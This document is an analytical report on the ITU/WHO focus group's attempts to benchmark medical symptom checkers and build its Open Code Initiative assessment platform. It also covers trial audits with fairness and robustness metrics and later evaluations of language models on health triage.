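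The last row of the table gives an idea of how much translating the cases could lower a score. Engineers fitted Ada's toy AI with a second interface that read SNOMED codes in FHIR format, and a script converted the cases. M1 fell from 0.79 to 0.56. The program and the patients were the same, so the translation must account for the drop, which ITU attributes to an incomplete mapping of the attributes. A finished mapping would presumably lose less, but the drop was more than seven times the gap between the companies' toy AIs. A ranking on such cases could therefore depend mostly on how well each company had translated the codes, and only slightly on the quality of its diagnoses.

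In a real benchmark, doctors would first have to turn written cases into codes, which would add further errors. The group's doctors wrote 35 fictional cases and developed guidelines for coding them. Several doctors then coded the same three cases independently and met several times to work out why their versions differed. Each company would also have had to map roughly 1,000 symptoms to its own vocabulary. The right answers are also uncertain. DEL10.14 cites a study in which six experienced physicians all agreed on the right triage for only 35% of vignettes.

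Earlier studies had avoided the coding problem by having people type vignettes into the apps. The group rejected this because it would not scale to a regular, automatic test. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, agree that manual entry scales poorly and add that different people often get different results when they enter the same case. These are good reasons not to rely on manual entry permanently, but weaker reasons against a single manual round, which could have shown as early as 2020 how the real products did on the doctors' own cases. But the group needed the companies' cooperation, and the difficulties in getting it were commercial.

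### What the companies could not or would not do

According to DEL10.14, companies could not hand over their products as sealed packages, so a real test would also have had to use an interface, with fresh cases for each round. Such a test would be possible but expensive. The same difficulty affects a proposal by England's Care Quality Commission, quoted by Painter and colleagues, for a national set of real patient histories "not shared with suppliers". If the products run on the suppliers' computers, the set stays secret for only one round, because testing sends the cases to the suppliers.

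The group's remedy was to write guidelines that would let doctors in many countries create and review cases in parallel. ITU's *TDD update (TG-Symptom)* (2020), a draft from May of that year, lists funding agencies, governments and the participants themselves as possible sources of money. Nobody had started collecting such cases when the group closed. Quality control was also a problem because the members, who had the most experience of checking cases, could not be allowed to see them beforehand.

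Companies also had little interest in appearing on a leaderboard below their rivals. The group proposed hiding participants' names, which might persuade more companies to take part, but a health ministry choosing a symptom checker learns little from an unnamed product's score. The group had also discussed letting companies opt out of publication. If they could do so after seeing their scores, most of the published results would be flattering. A better idea was to let users filter the results, for example to show only apps that work offline in Swahili and suit pregnant women. This would help buyers, and more companies would rank well in at least one table.

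The most convincing obstacle is the conflict of interest. The companies that sold symptom checkers had most of the knowledge about testing them. They could specify a benchmark, according to the ITU slides, "but we must not run it". In the trial versions, Babylon hosted the first platform and could see all the stored data, and Ada hosted the second. For the last version, the topic driver, an Ada employee, created the case set and uploaded every competitor's answers. This didn't matter when the trials used toy AIs, but no company should accept it in a test of real products.

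The proposed remedy was for a neutral body to recruit doctors with no ties to the participants, run the test and publish the results. The group hoped that GI-AI4H, the focus group's successor, would do this. The group still needed such a body after five years, which is strange because ITU and WHO had set up the focus group to make independent testing possible. ITU's explanation is that a temporary group could design a benchmark but could not host it permanently.

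The closest any real product came to being assessed was a trial audit, for which Ada Health and Healthily filled in a questionnaire. The auditors had to rewrite the questionnaire because the focus group's template assumed machine learning, while most symptom checkers of the time relied on medical knowledge entered by experts. The auditors scored the answers but could not assess how well the products performed. Companies also had less reason to volunteer for further checks because European law already required them to certify their symptom checkers as medical devices.

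### Would language models have solved the problem?

In 2023 the group thought that its hardest problem, translating cases into SNOMED, would soon disappear, because a program that can read ordinary text doesn't need coded cases. The group planned to rewrite its annotation tool for written vignettes and drop the coding. It also suggested that a language model could play the patient and answer a symptom checker's questions from the vignette. All the trial versions had supplied the symptoms at once, so they had never tested whether a program asks the right questions.

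The group never ran a large language model through its benchmark. ITU's final report overstates this when it says that such models "were not addressed at all by the group", since DEL10.14 has a three-page section on them.

Later work supports the group's view on coding. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 50 written vignettes without a shared vocabulary for the input. The answers still have to be matched, because one program may write "heart attack" and another "acute coronary syndrome". An older product that works from menus would also need a language model to translate each vignette, and its score would include that model's mistakes. Free text doesn't solve the problems of exposed cases, reluctant companies or conflicts of interest.

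The group wrongly expected that, because of liability, clinics would use symptom checkers based on language models long before the public could. Instead of waiting for specialized products, people turned to general AI chatbots. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that close to 20% of health-related conversations with AI chatbots concern symptoms or medical conditions.

### Testing since 2023

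OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the closest thing to the free-text benchmark the group had in mind. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria. Each conversation has its own criteria, so a model can answer in its own words. Liu and Liu used software to extract symptoms, diagnoses and treatments from all the conversations and link them to SNOMED, and found no missed terms in a sample of 100. The sample is small, but the result suggests that software can now do much of the coding that the group's doctors did.

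HealthBench would not have met the focus group's standards for independence. It is public, so developers can train on it, and OpenAI, which made it, sells the kind of models it tests. Most of its conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English. It also covers all kinds of health questions, and fewer than half of the conversations mention a specific disease, so a good score is only indirect evidence of skill at assessing symptoms.

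Synthetic patients may also be too easy to diagnose. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models read vignettes directly and named the right condition among their first three suggestions for about 95% of them. When laypeople read the vignettes and described the problem to the models, the figure dropped to 34.5%. This drop is much larger than the one the SNOMED interface caused, and a benchmark that uses complete vignettes cannot detect it.

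Breda and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested the whole conversation with real users. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of SymptomAI, a research system based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate, which supports the topic group's view that a benchmark should test a symptom checker's questions as well as its answers.

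For 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, clinicians compared SymptomAI's five suggestions with those of other clinicians who had read the same conversation. SymptomAI alone listed the right condition about 2.6 times as often as the clinician alone did. This is impressive, but the clinicians it was compared with could not ask their own questions, and the reported diagnoses may contain errors. Only 9% of participants reported a diagnosis. Google was also testing its own system, which is the conflict of interest that the topic group wanted to avoid.

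Outsiders have tested real products without waiting for a shared platform. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health underrated some emergencies and overrated some minor problems in vignettes written by clinicians. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 online, the British health service's symptom checker. Overall, 90% of the answers matched the expected triage. NHS 111 missed one emergency, a sudden form of glaucoma, by advising a call with a nurse, while both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to hospital unnecessarily. The test included only five emergencies, so a single miss changes a product's score on them by 20 percentage points.

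Such studies are hard to combine. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 of them and found triage accuracies of 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom apps, compared with 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for laypeople. Some of the spread among apps must reflect real differences between them, but the studies also used different cases, urgency levels and rules for setting the right answer. A common benchmark would have separated the differences between apps from the differences in how they were tested.

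Better cases would also help. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes based on patients whose incorrect triage had been reported to the authorities, and the symptom checker reached 91% accuracy. Regulators already hold such reports, so they could supply a neutral organizer with difficult, realistic cases. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) consider vignettes insufficient. They want researchers to recruit people before they fall ill and have them record their symptoms at home, along with the care they later receive. This would be slower and more expensive than sending vignettes to a server, but a company could not prepare for the cases beforehand.

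## What did the Open Code Initiative build, and was it used?

From 2020, the Open Code Initiative (OCI) wrote a common assessment platform where the topic groups could run their tests. In its final report, ITU fairly describes the result as "a running platform with the proof-of-concept". Users could log in and have a file of answers scored, but the test the focus group wanted most, a sealed run of a packaged model on hidden data, was not ready for routine use.

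### Two prototypes

The software originated at a workshop in Berlin in January 2020. By May, Steffen Vogler of the drug company Bayer, Marc Lecoultre of the Swiss firm ML Lab and Luis Oala of the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI had two prototypes, which they described in ITU's *FG-AI4H assessment platform* (2020). One was custom software that put the model in a container. A script sent the model test images one at a time, collected the answers and turned them into a report. This resembled the closed environment the focus group preferred, but at that stage the container returned only mock results.

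The other prototype was a copy of EvalAI, an open-source program for running machine learning contests. EvalAI already had user accounts and a way to set up contests, and it let users upload either a whole model or only its predictions. By January 2021 the team had settled on it. This was a sensible choice for a small team whose members worked for many different organizations, but EvalAI ran on Amazon's cloud, so the team put the whole platform there even though it wanted to avoid depending on one company's services. Later the team also had to modify EvalAI's older code.

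ITU's *Open Code Project Status Update* (2021) gives two aims for the platform. It would act as a neutral arbiter, because companies do not want to share their data or models and regulators therefore cannot inspect them. The team also wanted to turn each country's rules into automated tests, to make approval in many countries cheaper. The arbiter role follows directly from the 2018 plan. Automating the rules is much more ambitious, because a script cannot determine whether a product's stated purpose makes clinical sense. The team relied on questionnaires for such matters.

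### Six packages

The 2021 plan divided the software into six packages for acquiring data, storing data, labelling data, running models, evaluating them and reporting the results. During development the team merged data acquisition with storage, and the running of models with their evaluation. It also added a core package and, later, one for training, which brought the total back to six. The table combines the tasks in ITU's final report with the progress in ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023).

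| Package | Task | State in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Accounts, access rights and shared storage | Available to the other packages |
| Data acquisition and storage | Takes in data sets with their descriptions and patients' consent | Demonstration of storage and a catalogue |
| Annotation | Lets experts label data and review the labels | Integration of an outside labelling tool under way |
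| Training | Trains a model across hospitals without moving their records | Prototype in progress |
| Evaluation | Runs and scores models | Scoring of files in use; problems with packaged models |
| Reporting | Turns results into a readable report | Prototype; checklist tool for regulators in development |

The packages were meant to work in sequence. A hospital would upload a data set with a description of its origin, and the storage package would encrypt it. Experts would add the ground truth through the annotation package. The evaluation package would then take the labelled cases from storage, run a model on them and pass the scores to the reporting package. The plan also included a log of everyone who opened or used a data set, which would have been valuable for secret test data because DEL5.1 requires donors to disclose who has had access.

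The annotation package has the most influence on whether a score can be trusted. ITU reported that by September 2022 annotators, reviewers and supervisors had separate editing rights, and the platform recorded every annotation. Students at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam built the labelling tool, Visian. In July 2023 another student from the institute presented a program that labels medical images in advance for a human to correct. The meeting noted that such a program would need its own benchmark. Doctors who start from a program's suggestion may overlook its subtler mistakes, and the benchmark would then favour models that make the same mistakes.

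Training was a late addition, and a benchmark does not need it. In federated training, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. In March 2023 ITU recorded a suggestion to try this with data centres in Lausanne, Berlin, Helsinki and Brazil. In July the team was still implementing the method. At that month's meeting Manuel Capel of Inpher, an encryption company that worked with the OCI, described security problems in federated learning and a trade-off between privacy and performance. The final report's claim that the package "guarantees secure sharing of models" is therefore too strong.

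### One model's path through the platform

In the 2021 plan, a model for diabetic retinopathy would pass through these steps:

1. The organizer of the benchmark uploads the test data, a configuration file with the settings, and a script in the programming language Python that compares a model's answers with the ground truth. The platform checks the files before the benchmark opens.
2. The developer fills in a questionnaire about the model.
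3. The developer submits the model in a container. EvalAI also accepts a file of predictions.
4. The platform stores the container, puts it in a queue and runs it on the test data.
5. The script calculates the scores, and the platform returns them to the developer.
6. The reporting package turns the scores into a report, which the developer can download as a signed PDF and choose to publish or keep private.

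The test inputs stay hidden only if the developer chooses the container in step 3, because a developer who uploads predictions has already seen them. The team had the most trouble with the container.

*Open Code Initiative Evaluation Package* (Schörverth, Vogler and colleagues) reports that in January 2021 the initiative had a demonstration version on Amazon's cloud, the questionnaire, and a retinopathy model submitted in a container. Nobody had yet written the script to score the model. The reporting team could already display a retinopathy report, but its results presumably came from elsewhere.

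A year and a half later, ITU's *Report of the 15th meeting (Meeting O) of the Focus Group* (2022) recorded a successful evaluation for retinopathy and a first proof that the platform could evaluate a container. It also listed a basic question as still open: where and how to make the test data available to the container. The 2021 plan had assumed that the data would come from the storage package, so the link between storage and evaluation, which a secret test depends on, was still missing. In December 2022 ITU reported that the team had finished setting up the container system but was having trouble with permission settings on Amazon's cloud and had yet to develop an example benchmark.

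The July 2023 report repeats both problems, but it is hard to know how current they were because ITU copied passages from one meeting report to the next. For example, a full-time developer "joins from October" in the reports from September 2022, December 2022 and July 2023. The difficulty seems to have lasted, since the final report still lists testing a packaged model with images among the ophthalmology group's remaining tasks. The trials by the ophthalmology and symptom groups used uploaded files, the method that worked best but gives test data the least protection.

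### The first trial audits

The focus group did not want to judge models by accuracy alone, so it also developed an audit. In a trial audit, a mixed team practises reviewing a model with questionnaires and technical tests. Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *ML4H Auditing*, describe the first round, which covered three models:

- a model from a company in the United States and India that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina
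- models from Swiss neuroscientists that recognize Alzheimer's disease from a patient's age, sex and the volumes of brain regions
- a model from a German team that sorts images of single white blood cells into 15 types, to help diagnose leukaemia

The auditors chose these cases because the developers could share both the model and the test data. The round was therefore a trial of the audit procedure, not an independent test on undisclosed data.

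For retinopathy, the questionnaire alone revealed a serious mismatch between the developers' goal and their model. They wanted to detect the disease early, but the model only separated healthy eyes from diseased ones, which the auditors pointed out is a different task. The developers also could not say what kind of clinic the photographs came from or how many ophthalmologists had labelled them. They had removed unreadable photographs from the test set, although a clinic would have to deal with them. They reported that the model performed about as well as a clinician but gave no details of the comparison.

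The auditors then checked whether the model made more mistakes for some patients than for others. They looked mainly at the false negative rate, the share of diseased patients whom the model misses, and the false omission rate, the share of its "healthy" results that are wrong. For each group of patients they calculated

disparity = rate in the group / rate in the reference group,

and counted anything from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. If a model misses 10% of diseased patients in the reference group and 15% in another, for instance, the disparity is 1.5 and the result counts as unfair. The retinopathy model had its highest error rates by age among patients over 70, and it did worse for men than for women.

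The results by duration of diabetes are less convincing. The reference group was the 63% of patients whose recorded duration was zero years, and the auditors did not know whether these patients had diabetes. The rule also flagged the group with 30 or more years of diabetes, which had only six members and no wrong predictions. It flags unusually good results as well as bad ones, because a disparity of zero is outside the fair range, and it does not account for group size. A confidence interval for each disparity would have helped readers judge the results for small groups.

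For robustness, the auditors distorted the test images in various ways at three strengths. If E₀ is the model's error on the original images and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are its errors at the three strengths, the published measure is

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ − 3E₀) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃).

This measure, the share of the total error that the distortion added, was 0.08 for a slight warping of the image, 0.55 for changes in brightness and 0.77 for simulated frost. The average error rose from 0.22 on the original images to 0.24, 0.49 and 0.99 respectively.

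The error for brightness is the most worrying, because lighting and cameras differ between clinics. The frost error of 0.99 needs an explanation, such as a test set in which almost all images belong to one class, because random guessing in a task with two answers would be wrong only about half the time. It also has little practical meaning, since frost is a problem for outdoor cameras. The team seems to have seen the need for better distortions, as by January 2021 it had a research project on plausible ones for medical images.

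Despite these weaknesses, the audit found problems that a single accuracy score would have hidden, and it gave the developers specific things to fix. But it depended on good records. The auditors could not compare patient groups for the leukaemia model because its images came without the necessary patient information.

### The second round: plans and results

The second round was much larger. ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022), a playbook from that February, announces 11 topic groups and a radiology subgroup but lists only ten and the subgroup. The topics included malaria, psychiatry, snakebite, dentistry and falls. Each audit team was to have eight members, two each from AI, clinical medicine, regulation and ethics, or at least one from each field if people were scarce. Programmers would help the teams with their scripts, and an advisory group would review their work.

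Teams could choose their own checklists and methods as long as they documented them, so that the focus group could later compare the approaches. This is a good way to improve an audit procedure, but it makes models hard to compare because two teams may give the same model different scores.

The playbook expected a lot from every team:

- an audit report
- a configuration file and scoring script, so that the platform could repeat the audit automatically
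- a scientific paper, for a special collection in the *Journal of Medical Systems* or another outlet

A review of all the audits would follow. By June 2022, 12 topic groups had enrolled and four had completed an audit report, and the number of completed reports was still four in September. The dental, psychiatry and outbreak groups had also reached the stage of preparing a journal manuscript. In December the working group responsible for the audits gave no report of its own, and the OCI was still planning preliminary scoring scripts for the topic groups. Henry Hoffmann of the symptom group asked whether groups could edit their own questionnaires and was told they could not yet do so properly.

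The meeting reports give the number of completed audits but do not summarize their findings. Not every completed audit measured a model's performance; the symptom group's questionnaire audit, for example, did not.

### Who used the platform?

According to ITU, more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents took part in the OCI. They helped develop the platform, so their number is not evidence that anyone relied on it. The OCI's GitHub page credits nine topic groups with validating the platform during the trial audits, but names no regulator or hospital that used it to decide on a product. The list of nine is also doubtful, because it includes dermatology, which was not among the groups in the playbook, and leaves out dentistry, which had got as far as a manuscript.

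Regulators appear mainly as future users. In July 2023 Pradeep Balachandran, who led the reporting package, presented ITU's *Policy framework design for the standardization of AI-for-health assessment platform* (2023), a project to guide ministries and regulators through adopting the platform. The project was to weigh the costs and risks for each country, especially poorer ones. Its guidance would be useful once the service was finished.

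The team knew it needed more users. At the July meeting, Oala said that maintenance was critical if the work was to continue, and participants discussed how to attract more people, possibly including companies. They considered connecting the platform to Kaggle and OpenML, websites that many machine learning developers already use. This might have brought in developers, but not necessarily the regulators whose needs the platform, unlike contest sites, was meant to serve.

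The code is public. The GitHub page lists 14 repositories, including the platform, an annotation tool and a starter kit for new benchmarks. The platform's repository has three stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and four copies made by other users. These numbers are very small, but they are weak evidence about use, because people can submit a model to a hosted platform without copying its code.

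### After the focus group

ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the focus group's successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H), on 5 July 2023, the last day of the group's final full meeting. The OCI team expected the platform to be operational for the new initiative. According to ITU's page on the focus group, the OCI became the Open Code Infrastructure within GI-AI4H, a name that suggests a permanent service.

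Benchmarking was to be a smaller part of the successor's work, however. In June 2022, participants had favoured a body that would also help make AI products available and get them adopted. A year later they discussed pilot projects in underserved areas, bringing investors and developers together, and finding funding. The broader scope is understandable, because a health ministry needs more than a score to introduce a product, but it meant that the unfinished test service would have to compete with many other projects for funds and staff.

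Data annotation was the OCI's most promising candidate for a formal ITU standard. Lecoultre was working on a proposal with the editors of DEL5.3, the focus group's document on annotation, and the GitHub page gives annotation as a good example of a standard that developers could test with real code. It is a sensible place to start because hospitals and companies can follow common labelling rules without handing over a model or a secret data set.

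The successor first met in Riyadh from 30 October to 2 November 2023, according to HealthAI, which took part. On the opening day, according to the agenda from ITU (2023), Lecoultre introduced an "ideathon", a contest for project ideas, on the theme of the Open Code Initiative. Arun Shroff, who had led the ophthalmology group, was also scheduled to speak, now about using AI to detect diabetic retinopathy in Senegal with ITU and the country's Ministry of Health rather than about the benchmark.
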